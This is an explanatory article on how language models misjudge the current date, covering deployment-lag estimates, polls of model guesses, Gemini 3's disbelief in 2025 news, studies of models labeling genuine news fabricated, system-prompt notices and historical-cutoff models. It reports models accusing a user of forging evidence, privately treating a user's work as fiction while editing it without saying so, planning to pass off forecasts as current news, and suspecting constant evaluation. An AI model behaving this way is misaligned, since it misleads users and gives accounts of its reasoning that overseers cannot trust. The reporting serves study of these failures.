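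A more typical model has the median lag of about five and a half months and is used for fourteen months. The best guess for the date is twelve and a half months after the cutoff, which is wrong by three and a half months on average, compared with twelve and a half months for guessing the cutoff date. Averaged over cutoffs in each month of the year, the cutoff year is right for 11% of the period of use and the following year for 70%. With a lag of only three months, as for some recent models, the cutoff year is right for 21% and the following year still for 70%. Guessing the year after the training data end is therefore a good rule of thumb.

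The assumption of even use is only rough. The best guess of the current year moves earlier if most people switch to a successor within months, and later if they download an open model and run it for years.

A model also has to start from the right knowledge cutoff, which is harder. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, the median model placed its own cutoff seven months too early. Such a model would need to add nearly twenty months to its estimated cutoff to arrive at the current date.

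### What current models guess

For *what year is it ?*, the software company Opper asked ten models on March 27, 2026 to choose the current year from 2024 to 2027. Five chose 2024 (Llama 4 Scout, Gemini 3 Flash, Mistral Large, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2), and two chose 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.5). Three correctly chose 2026 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro).

The models that gave the correct year probably got it from their prompts or the web. OpenAI's o3 cited a date at the top of its conversation, and Sonar cited web pages. GPT-5 gave no source, but developers complain in a forum thread, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, that OpenAI adds the date to prompts without being asked. The seven models with no sign of such help all guessed too early a year.

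Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the right method. It answered that the year was most likely 2025, based on training data that ran into early 2025 and on how long developers usually keep models in use. Adding twelve and a half months to early 2025 would have given early 2026, which was correct. Its estimate of its cutoff was also too early, since Anthropic says the model's training data run to August 2025.

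Claude Opus 4.7 made the same mistake on May 15 in Opper's *What year is it today?*, which let six models answer freely and then see each other's answers. It wrote that its knowledge reached into 2025 and that people typically use models for a year or more after the cutoff, but it still settled on 2025. Its training data run to January 2026, so it chose a year that had ended before its data did. These models described the correction for elapsed time but did not apply it.

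Opus 4.7 did much better when given the date. Six days earlier, the blogger sphelps had asked it what it could infer about the world after its cutoff, as described in *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*. sphelps used Anthropic's web interface, where the system prompt included the date. Opus 4.7 correctly put the date at around May 9, 2026, and added that it might be in a test with a frozen date.

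Telling a model the date does not always make it treat that date as the present. In a single report, *Kagi GLM 4.7 and Research Assistant mis-handle current date context*, a user of the search company Kagi said that the Chinese model GLM-4.7 noticed a timestamp of May 6, 2026 in its instructions but described it as a future date.

Models may also fail to assume the present when a question depends on it. The LessWrong post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December* describes asking models about "December" without giving a year. People usually take this to mean the most recent December, but GPT-4o, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude and Gemini often did not. When asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December, one model answered yes. The post includes few systematic tests, and a question with an odd premise may lead to an odd interpretation. Still, the results suggest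 that a model's answer to "What year is it?" may be a poor guide to how it interprets other questions.

Opper's polls are also informal. Each model answered only once or a few times, and readers can't see the full prompts. The May discussion also tested how models respond to being told the right date. GPT-5.5 reported that its instructions gave the date as May 15, 2026. Ministral 3 8B, the smallest model in the discussion, accepted this and changed its answer from 2024 to 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its answer of 2024 and suggested that the later years were hallucinations. GLM 5.1, which also said 2024, called GPT-5.5's date "suspiciously precise".

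## Gemini 3's refusal to believe it was 2025

A model that has the date wrong may also reject true reports, because news from after its cutoff seems to come from the future. The best-known example is Gemini 3, which Google released on November 18, 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, had early access to the model and posted on X about one of his conversations with it. Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, quotes his account.

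When Karpathy told the model that it was 2025, it insisted the year was still 2024 and that he must be tricking it or playing an elaborate joke. He gave it articles and images from 2025, and it called them all fake. It accused him of making them with generative AI and listed "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries. When he showed it Google Image Search results, it pointed to tiny details in the thumbnails as proof that they were AI-generated.

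Karpathy then realized he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. Once he did, the model searched the web and accepted that he had been right. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model apologised, and Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) mentions its astonishment in the headline.

Karpathy suspected that Google had given him an earlier version of the model with a stale system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, the model had to choose between the date its developer gave and the one the user gave, and trusting the developer was defensible. But an old date doesn't explain why the model claimed to find signs of forgery in real articles when it could have said that it had no way to check them. This suggests that it had settled on its conclusion before examining them.

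### How a wrong date makes true news look invented

A model that has the date wrong can reach this kind of conclusion even if its reasoning is sound. Suppose it reads 10,000 articles, of which 500 are invented, and 250 of the invented ones report something startling. A year has passed since the model's cutoff, and so much has changed that 950 of the 9,500 genuine articles are just as startling. Then 950 of the 1,200 startling articles, or 79%, are genuine.

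Now suppose the model is right about how common fakes are, and its only mistake is to think that no time has passed. It expects perhaps 0.1% of genuine articles to be that startling, which is nine or ten articles. Since it also expects 250 invented ones, it gives a startling article only about a 4% chance of being genuine.

In general, if g is the share of genuine articles that are startling,

P(genuine, given startling) = 0.95g / (0.95g + 0.025)

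The table assumes that g rises steadily with the time since the cutoff, from 0.1% at the start to 10% after a year.

| Time the model thinks has passed | Startling share of genuine articles | Chance that a startling article is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 4% |
| 1 month | 0.9% | 26% |
| 3 months | 2.6% | 49% |
| 6 months | 5% | 66% |
| 12 months | 10% | 79% |

So the model doesn't need the exact date. In this example, it gives a startling article better than even odds if it assumes somewhat more than three months have passed.

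The same arithmetic suggests why a web search convinced Gemini 3 when Karpathy's evidence had not. Someone who would invent one article could easily invent ten, so more articles from the same person add little. A search engine is a separate source. If it confirms 90% of real events but only 1% of invented ones, one confirmation multiplies the odds by 90 and raises the probability from 4% to 77%, even if the model still has the date wrong.

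### Doubts with the right date in the prompt

Gemini 3 often rejected the correct date even when the prompt stated it. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Google shows users a summary of that reasoning. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, described on LessWrong the summary she saw after asking the model to edit her work. As Mowshowitz recounts, the system prompt gave the date as November 18, 2025, but the model took this to be in the future and decided to treat the newsletter as fiction. It also doubted that GPT-5 was real, although OpenAI had released it in August. It then returned the edits with no hint that it considered the whole newsletter invented. Another user, Williawa, said that Gemini doubted the date in a substantial fraction of sessions in the coding tool Cursor and sometimes doubted its web search results too.

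Google had not fixed this three months later. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post by Jeff Kaufman from February 12, 2026, describes asking Gemini 3 Pro who led the Department of War, as the US government had begun to call the Department of Defense. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its thoughts it wrote that the search results, which mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president, looked like satire or an alternate reality. When Kaufman asked about the leading language models, it described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 in its thoughts as speculative, though both were on sale.

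The doubt about Trump is odd, because he won the election in November 2024 and Google gives January 2025 as the model's cutoff. In another set of thoughts, the model called a Trump victory "counterfactual". This may be because training data covers the last months before a cutoff thinly, so it probably contained far more text that treated the election as undecided than text that treated Trump as president.

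Kaufman's other examples show that giving the model the correct date can increase its doubt. When he asked about an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* that Vance had hosted from the White House, the model concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated. It took the current time in its prompt, February 12, 2026, as further evidence of a test. When he asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered a faulty system clock, a request for predictions, and the possibility that it was "a future model with future data", which was roughly true. It then planned to write a forecast and present it as current news. This is the most worrying of the examples, because a reader could not tell which events had happened.

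A model that is right about the date could still have these doubts if its estimate of the number of fakes is high. If the model in the worked example is right that a year has passed but estimates that half of all articles are invented, a startling article has only a 17% chance of being genuine. Blair's other observations suggest this explanation. She said that Gemini often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment at 99% or more, and that even during a casual coding task it put the chance that it was being evaluated between 10% and 65%. A model that judges its whole environment to be artificial also has no reason to treat web search as a separate source.

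It's hard to know how strong this evidence is. People post conversations because they are funny, and are less likely to post ones in which a model accepts the date. Kaufman's first example is better evidence than most because it was the first question he thought of trying for his post, but all his examples come from one person. The thoughts are also summaries, so a vivid phrase may not have been in the original reasoning. A model can also raise the idea that it is being tested and then drop it. Kaufman found that the final answers were nearly always reasonable, and that the main problem was the time and tokens the model spent building elaborate hypotheticals.

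### Other Gemini models and the role of post-training

Users had reported the same behaviour before Gemini 3. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user working on a script in April 2025 noticed that the model's thoughts described dates in 2025 as far in the future and probably the result of a wrong system clock. The model apologised as soon as the user asked what day it was. *Gemini 2.5 Web browsing cutoff of June 20, 2024* describes another user, who uploaded four documents about events from January to March 2025, including articles from NPR and TIME. The model still replied that it had checked several reputable sources and that the date was June 20, 2024. It may have made up these checks, or its browsing tool may have returned old copies of the pages.

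The reports continued in 2026. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, raoul described showing Gemini a picture of a log dated 2026, and the model treated the date as a bug. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity accepted the model's offer to add references about a war to a website. None of the links worked, and the model's explanation was that it had treated 2026 as the future. The same user got good, current links from the Gemini web app, so the problem may depend on the product as much as on the model.

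Google released the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on February 19, 2026 with the same January 2025 cutoff, so its training data were more than a year old. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) warns that such a model might still have seen the physics olympiad exam held in July 2025. Developers commonly build several releases on one pre-trained model, and the data they add in post-training can be newer than the stated cutoff.

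The best evidence on these models comes from Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, published in June 2026. The company's interpretability team used 800 prompts that asked models to summarize documents dated 2026. Another model judged whether each response, or the thoughts behind it, expressed doubt that it was 2026, which the team calls "date confusion". Gemini 3 Flash showed date confusion after supervised fine-tuning, but Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo2, did not.

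To find the cause, the researchers fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data, changing only the answers. The resulting model doubted the date when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the answers were the ones used to train Olmo 3, which came from the Chinese models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. When the researchers mixed the two sets at random, doubt increased with the share of Gemini's answers.

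In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the doubt, and doing the reverse removed it. But when the researchers deleted the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the others, the doubt hardly changed. They suspect the doubt fits so well with the rest of Gemini's behaviour that the model develops it even without those prompts, though they can't say which examples are responsible.

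Every run used the same outdated pre-training text, yet the model doubted the date only after some kinds of fine-tuning. Old text may be necessary for this kind of disbelief, but it isn't enough to cause it. This fits the experiments of van Adrichem and colleagues, in which the dates in fine-tuning examples determined the year a model stated.

Blair had suggested a different cause, that Google had trained Gemini too heavily on evaluations with reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers, and so the model came to suspect tests everywhere. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* counts against the simplest version of this explanation. On a range of safety tests, versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only had pre-training and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the finished products. Reinforcement learning could still be the original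 source if it made an earlier model suspicious and Google then used that model's answers for fine-tuning.

The team also used a model to label the thoughts and answers from 50,000 user prompts, and warns that many of the behaviours it flagged were probably false alarms. The same may apply to the date test. False alarms can't easily explain why the result changed with the training answers, but they make any single percentage less reliable. It's also unclear whether the problem is specific to Gemini. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test on two of Google's open Gemma models and found that they doubted the date, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen3.5 did.

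### Genuine news that models call fabricated

None of these tests covers Gemini 4, but a November 2026 paper includes Gemini 3.7 Flash and models from four other developers. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) studies systems that search the news to make forecasts. Zhang and Stadie showed four of the five models 975 short passages of market news from 2026, one at a time, and asked whether each was fabricated. One in five passages was fabricated. The prompt gave the correct date and told the models to judge the content and not the dates, so a mistaken belief about the year should have had little effect on their answers.

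The models called 98% of the invented passages fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones. The table gives the figures for each model. Its last column comes from a separate task, in which the models forecast share prices from five passages, including an invented one. It shows how often a forecast that had contradicted the invented passage changed to agree with it.

| Model | Invented passages called fabricated | Genuine passages called fabricated | Forecasts that moved to the invented article's side |
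|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% | 87% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% | 75% |

Claude Sonnet 5 labeled real news as fabricated more often than Gemini did. At these error rates, if only 5% of the news were fabricated, as in the worked example, about nine in ten of the passages the models labeled as fabricated would be real.

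When Zhang and Stadie told models that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. So the models could tell which passage was the most doubtful, but they were far too quick to doubt passages they judged one at a time. Zhang and Stadie's explanation, that real and invented news look alike to a model because it can't check events from after its cutoff, is therefore only partly right. However, AI models wrote the invented articles, and a careful human forger might be harder to catch.

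Other features of the test could have raised the figure for genuine news. Asking whether something is fabricated invites suspicion, and a 220-word piece cut from the middle of an article can look strange. The test also had no comparison group of genuine news from before the models' cutoffs, so it's unclear how much of the 46% is due to novelty. A model might well call a fair share of old market news fabricated too.

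The more surprising result, in the last column of the table, is that the same models that called nearly every invented passage fabricated still relied on such passages in their forecasts, even though the prompt warned them that the evidence might be unreliable. Three of the models also had to explain their forecasts. In the simplest setup, they gave the invented event as a reason in 95% of the explanations and questioned whether it was real in only 6%. A model's answers about a document are therefore a poor guide to how much the document influences it. Gemini 3 had shown a related mismatch when it treated Blair's newsletter as fiction in its thoughts but edited it normally.

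### When doubt is reasonable

False documents reach models, including through channels that look trustworthy. Zhang and Stadie point to two cases from before chatbots were common. In 2015, someone filed a false offer to buy the cosmetics company Avon in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's database, and Avon's shares rose 20%. In 2021, a press-release service distributed a fake announcement of a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin, and Litecoin's price rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story. A model that accepts whatever it retrieves would have repeated both stories as fact.

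A model can also reasonably suspect that it is being tested. Developers often test models in invented settings, and users ask them to edit fiction or play out hypotheticals. The 800 prompts that Google DeepMind used to measure date confusion were a test, so a model that said so would have been right about that but wrong to conclude that the year was also false.

How much a model should doubt startling news depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. In the worked example, a model that accepts every startling article is wrong 250 times out of 1,200, and one that rejects them all is wrong 950 times. It might still be better for an automated trading system to ignore a startling report until a second source confirms it, because acting on a single fake could be very expensive. For an assistant that answers questions about the news, rejecting true reports is usually the worse mistake,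 as when ChatGPT denied in January 2026 that the United States had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

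## What developers tell models about the date and recent events

The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) recounts how Wired reporters asked several chatbots about the American attack on Caracas on January 3, 2026. Within hours of the attack, ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, replied that Maduro was still president as of late 2025 and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation.

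Wired called such answers "expected behavior", because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center, which wrote the CJR article, disagreed. When its researchers put the same question to ChatGPT on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers blamed the automated routing that controls which questions trigger a search. Companies don't run a search for every question because searching is expensive and slow. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it less computing power. CJR argues that such errors are a product defect, since the companies advertise live search as the way to keep answers current.

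The cutoff can't be the whole explanation, but one repeat two days later is weak evidence that the routing is inconsistent. By then there were far more reports to find, and OpenAI could have changed the routing. The missing search doesn't explain the flat denial either, because a model with no information from the past fifteen months could have expressed uncertainty.

The two mistakes may be connected. To decide whether a question needs a search, a system has to estimate whether the answer could have changed. If it treats a question about an invasion as having a false premise, it may skip the search. A tendency to underestimate change could therefore prevent the search that would have corrected the error.

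### Anthropic's rule for later events

Developers can address both mistakes in the system prompt, but few publish theirs. According to Willison (2026), *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Anthropic is the only major AI company that publishes the prompts for its chat products. Outsiders mostly have to infer OpenAI's and Google's instructions from how their products behave. In its public description of ChatGPT's search, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT will "choose to search the Web based on what you ask" (quoted in CJR).

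The archive in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) goes back to July 2024, when Anthropic told Claude 3 Opus to answer as a highly informed person in August 2023, its cutoff, would if they were talking to someone from the current date. Anthropic gives nearly the same instruction in the November 2026 prompt in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), where the model should answer "the way a highly informed individual in May 2026 would." (Anthropic publishes the prompts in English on pages in several languages.) Software fills in the current date and time. In the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, the date appears only once, near the end. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, points out that this placement makes sense for caching, because a company can process the unchanging start of a prompt once and reuse it.

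A well-informed person from May who learned it was November would assume they had missed some news. The comparison also gives the model its cutoff and the current date, so it doesn't have to estimate either. This addresses the first of the three failures, misjudging how much time has passed. But it may correct only the year the model states. When van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small model to use a year in its prompt, the model stated that year in 94.6% of cases, but its verbs implied that year in only 1.7%.

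Anthropic's prompts also address the second failure, disbelief. In the Opus 5 prompt, Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about later events that it can't check without a search. ChatGPT's answer about Maduro would have broken this rule even without a search. The rule also protects against believing false news.

Staying neutral makes more sense for startling claims than for ordinary ones. In the worked example about Gemini 3, a startling article has about a 60% chance of being genuine five months after the cutoff, while an ordinary one has about a 97% chance. A model that declines to confirm a report that a company has hired a new finance director is more cautious than the evidence requires, but calling the report a fake would be a much bigger mistake.

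An older prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku also addressed the last months before the training cutoff, which the training data covers sparsely. Anthropic told the model to answer questions about events close to the cutoff, such as Trump's election in 2024, but to warn that its information might be limited. The 2026 prompts have only a more general instruction to admit uncertainty.

These prompts apply to Anthropic's website and apps, but not to its API, the interface other companies' software uses to access the models. Those companies have to write their own instructions. Researchers also usually test models through an API, so Claude Sonnet 5 probably didn't have this rule when Zhang and Stadie found that it called 68% of genuine news passages fabricated.

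None of these instructions address the third failure, expecting too little change. The prompts tell Claude to warn that facts such as who holds an office may be outdated, but give no estimate of how likely that is. Suppose a country changes its leader every four years on average, and a user asks for the leaders of 20 countries five months after the cutoff. Each name has about a 10% chance of being outdated, so about two probably are, and the chance that all 20 are still right is only about 11%. A model given the current date can work out that five months have passed, but it still has to estimate how often leaders change.

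### Notices about single events

Anthropic has sometimes stated a particular event in the prompt as a fact. The table shows which of seven prompts did this.

| Model | Date of prompt | Cutoff in the prompt | Event stated as fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Jul 12, 2024 | Aug 2023 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 5, 2026 | End of May 2025 | 2024 US election |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Feb 17, 2026 | Start of Aug 2025 | None |
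| Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 16, 2026 | End of Jan 2026 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | End of Jan 2026 | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | Jul 24, 2026 | End of May 2026 | Suspension of two Claude models |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 1, 2026 | End of Jun 2026 | None |

The election notice told Opus 4.6 that Donald Trump had beaten Kamala Harris and had taken office on January 20, 2025. Both events came before the model's cutoff, so it should have known about them. Willison explains that the model would otherwise deny that Trump was president, because its training data included little about his second term and a lot about his false claim to have won in 2020. If so, the old text made the true statement that Trump had won look like a well-known false one. Gemini 3 had a similar problem when it called Trump's victory "counterfactual".

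Willison compared only the Opus models and links the removal of the notice to Opus 4.7's later cutoff. But Anthropic had already left the notice out of the prompt for Sonnet 4.6, which came out twelve days after Opus 4.6 and had a cutoff only about two months later than that model's. Two more months of text may have made the notice unnecessary, or Anthropic may have fixed the problem in training. The next prompt, in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), also lacked the notice.

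According to the Opus 5 notice, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026 and suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic explains that these events happened after the end of the model's training data, "so Claude knows about them only from this notice." It tells the model to confirm the events if asked, not to deny them, and to check for newer information when it can search. When Willison (2026) quoted the notice on August 9, he thought it was meant to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls.

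This notice is better designed than the one about the election because it explains why the model has no information about the event. That explanation gives the model less reason to treat the gap as evidence that the event didn't happen. But the prompts show what Anthropic asks Opus 5 to do, not how reliably it does it.

A notice also informs only the model that receives it, and only about the event it describes. The November 9 prompts in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) and *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) don't mention the suspension. It happened more than four months after Opus 4.7's cutoff. Fable 5.1's training data run to the end of June, so they should include the suspension, but only in their last three weeks, where coverage is likely to be thinnest.

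The prompts go out of date too. In July, Anthropic told Opus 5 that users might be confused because it sometimes answered questions they had meant for Fable 5, and added "it's very recent!" The same words were still in the November prompt. But Anthropic did update the prompt for Opus 4.7. The April version described the model as the company's most advanced, while the November version placed it in an earlier generation and listed the newer Claude models. This should keep Opus 4.7 from casting doubt on the existence of its successors, as Gemini 3 did with GPT-5.

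### Instructions to search

Anthropic mostly tells Claude to suggest a web search to the user for events after its training cutoff. In April 2026, Anthropic also told Opus 4.7 to look for missing information with its tools, including search, before asking the user for it.

A stronger instruction is missing from the published prompt. *Claude Opus 4.7*, a user's comparison of prompts from March 20 and April 17, shows a new section called "search_first" at the top of the rules for Claude's behaviour. In copies that users have posted, this section requires the model to search before answering any factual question about the present, however confident it is. Anthropic probably adds such sections separately. According to a reply Willison got from Fable 5.1, its guidelines for web search came in a block outside the published prompt. A model can be wrong about its own instructions, but a separate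 block would explain why the published prompts contain so little about when to search.

There is good reason to ignore the model's confidence. A model could be almost certain that Maduro was president because years of text described him that way, but that text contains nothing about what happened after it ended. Searching every time also removes the need to judge whether the answer could have changed, which may be the step ChatGPT's routing got wrong. However, it makes responses slower and more expensive for many questions whose answers haven't changed.

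Search mainly helps a model overcome disbelief, and it can also supply the date. Gemini 3 accepted that it was 2025 once it could search. But in the first hours after an event, most pages about the subject were written before it happened. Perplexity's "as of late 2025" might have come from such pages, which could not have mentioned the raid and so were no evidence against it. Search can also give a forecasting model newer evidence, but the model still has to judge how much will change next.

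### Training a model to use its newest knowledge

Developers can also try to fix the problem in training. *Set the Clock* tested this in 2024 on Llama 2, whose answers tended to be about three years behind its training data. The researchers took tables from Wikipedia, had GPT-4 turn them into questions, and kept 20,148 that had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They checked 200 by hand and found 92.5% correct.

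The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct answer for a given year. The simplest remedy was a prompt that asked for the answer as of 2022 and included five examples with answers from that year. They also fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions with 2022 answers, without mentioning any date. They chose questions that the model already had some chance of answering correctly, because training a model on facts it doesn't know can encourage it to make things up. In a third, "adaptive" method, they trained the model on the newest answer it seemed to know for each question. The table shows the results for the largest version of Llama 2.

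| Method | Score for 2021 answers | Score for 2022 answers | Score for the best-matching year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt naming 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning to 2021 | 29.2 | 20.8 | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuning to 2022 | 23.7 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 23.5 | 25.7 | 57.9 |

The last column scores each answer against the correct answer from whichever year it matched best. These scores hardly change, so the training mostly affected which year's answer the model gave, not how often its answer had been correct in some year. Two comparisons support this. Neither training on answers from random years nor training on an ordinary set of questions moved the model towards recent answers. No Wikipedia page supplied questions for both training and testing, so the model couldn't just memorize the new answers.

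Prompting worked almost as well as fine-tuning the model to 2022, which suggests that a date and a few examples may be enough to bring out most of the information a model has about a recent year. But the best score for 2022 was only half the score for the best-matching year. *Set the Clock* also compared target years and found that the model was easiest to move to 2019, probably because its training data contained less text about later years.

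Ordinary post-training did not solve the problem. Tülu 2, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions, scored 16.2 for 2022 answers, slightly below the original model. In 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues found that the base versions of OLMo2, a later model, also usually gave outdated answers. Their experiments with shifted dates extended the idea from facts to the date itself by changing the year a model stated.

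This kind of training can bring a model's answers up to its cutoff, but it can't supply facts from after it. The questions in the data set averaged about 16 different answers over some 21 years, so the typical answer changed about every year and a half. A model that always gave the newest answer in its training data would still be out of date on perhaps half the questions a year after its cutoff.

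## Models trained only on text from before 1931

Prompts, searches and extra training can correct a model's facts, but they don't show whether it underestimates change. Testing this on a new model means waiting months or years to see what happens. With a model that has a very old cutoff, researchers can check predictions immediately because the outcomes are already known.

In a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans proposed training models only on text from before a chosen date. His simplest example is a model trained on text up to 2019 and tested on the next five years. Testers could check whether it predicted a pandemic, or give it the early reports from 2020 and ask it to predict the following six months, which human forecasters often got wrong.

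Two ways of imitating an old cutoff take less computing than training a model from scratch, but neither is reliable. Researchers can tell a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) warns that this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, and when Qian and colleagues tried something similar, GPT-5 still used its knowledge of financial figures. Researchers can also take a finished model and train it further on older text. *Time Machine GPT* (Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small models and the names of 310 national leaders who took office between 2013 and 2020. The retrained models still showed suspicious familiarity with the names well before the leaders took office. Researchers who want a model without later knowledge therefore have to train it from scratch.

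### talkie and its modern twin

In April, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) released the largest model of this kind they knew of, which they described in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright has expired on works published up to then.

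They also trained a twin with the same design on modern web text. According to talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, the twin also learned from 260 billion tokens, so the main difference between the models is the text. talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests of knowledge, but removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 cuts the gap by about half. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from bad scans. In a controlled experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

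To study how well talkie predicts the future, Levine and colleagues measured the model's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the New York Times feature "On This Day" and averaged the results by decade. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

The test measured the probability talkie assigned to some sentences. It didn't ask the model to predict anything, but InternetUA's *Не знає про комп'ютери, але пише код* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that the model could not predict a single major catastrophe, including the Second World War.

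### What a rise in surprise means

Levine and colleagues measure surprise in bits per byte. In plain English text, each letter, space or punctuation mark is one byte, so this is the same as the surprise per character that Zhu and colleagues used. Models split text into tokens in different ways, so measuring surprise per byte rather than per token makes them easier to compare.

Suppose two descriptions are each 100 bytes long, about the length of a headline with a few details. If the first averages 1.1 bits of surprise per byte and the second 1.4, their totals are 110 and 140 bits. The 30-bit difference makes the second about a billion (2^30) times less probable under the model, even though 0.3 bits per byte looks small on a chart.

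This doesn't mean that the model gave the event a one-in-a-billion chance. The figure is the probability of those exact words in that order, out of everything the text could have said. It can be split roughly into two parts:

bits for the text = bits for the event + bits for the wording, given the event

The second part is usually much larger. Even a reader who knows that a treaty was signed yesterday can't guess the whole sentence a newspaper will use to report it.

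The part that depends on the event is small. An event to which a forecaster gave a 10% chance carries 3.3 bits of surprise, and one with a 1% chance carries 6.6. A model that put the chance at 1% when it was really 10% made a serious mistake, but the mistake adds only 3.3 bits to the description. Averaged over 100 bytes, that is 0.03 bits per byte, a tenth of the rise in the example. An error of this size could easily go unnoticed in a chart of average surprise, and the chart could also show a large rise when the model made no such error.

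Levine and colleagues took their idea from the company Calcifer Computing, whose research shows that the raw probability of a text can be misleading. In *A Model of the Language Process*, Duderstadt and Helm (2026) trained a model on dated American text from 1990 to 2019, so that they could specify the year. When they had it complete "President ___ made a speech today", Obama was the most probable name whichever year they specified. They then treated four candidate names as equally likely at the start and measured how well each completed sentence fitted each year. With this correction, the model matched the presidents to their terms. The talkie chart doesn't compare alternatives in this way.

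### The same test with a cutoff of 1913

Two months after talkie came out, a second team repeated the test with more controls. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.2 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries and measured the surprise of TypewriterLM, talkie and several other models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as a modern comparison. The table shows the average surprise, in bits per byte, for events before and after each model's cutoff.

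| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 | 0.31 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.67 | 2.25 | 0.58 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 0.37 |
| talkie | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2023 | 0.86 | 1.21 | 0.36 |

The historical models' surprise begins to rise around their cutoffs, while Llama's stays nearly flat across the three centuries, falling slightly towards the present. The rise therefore occurs because the historical models' training text doesn't cover the later events, not because Wikipedia's descriptions of recent events are harder to predict in general.

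Luo and colleagues also tested what the models could recall. They asked about each event without giving its year and kept the 1,744 questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered correctly. Gemini then graded the historical models' answers. Under the strict standard, an answer had to include the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. The chat version of talkie met this standard for 34.5% of events before its cutoff and none of the 1,025 after it. Without the year requirement, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%.

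This is strong evidence that talkie's knowledge stops close to the intended date. The evidence for TypewriterLM is weaker. Its better-performing chat version passed the strict test for only 6.2% of events before 1913 and 0.1% of those after, so its training text could have covered many later events that the model failed to recall.

The test by Luo and colleagues has another problem as a measure of anticipation. The model is given a short question, then the description of an event, and last the sentence "This took place in" with the year. Because the year comes last, the model predicts the description without any indication that the event is in the future, so the score doesn't measure what the model would predict for 1969. The score also includes the year itself. The number 1969 rarely appears in text from before 1914, so a model trained on that text gets a higher surprise score for any event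 from 1969, however ordinary.

### New words, old style and chosen events

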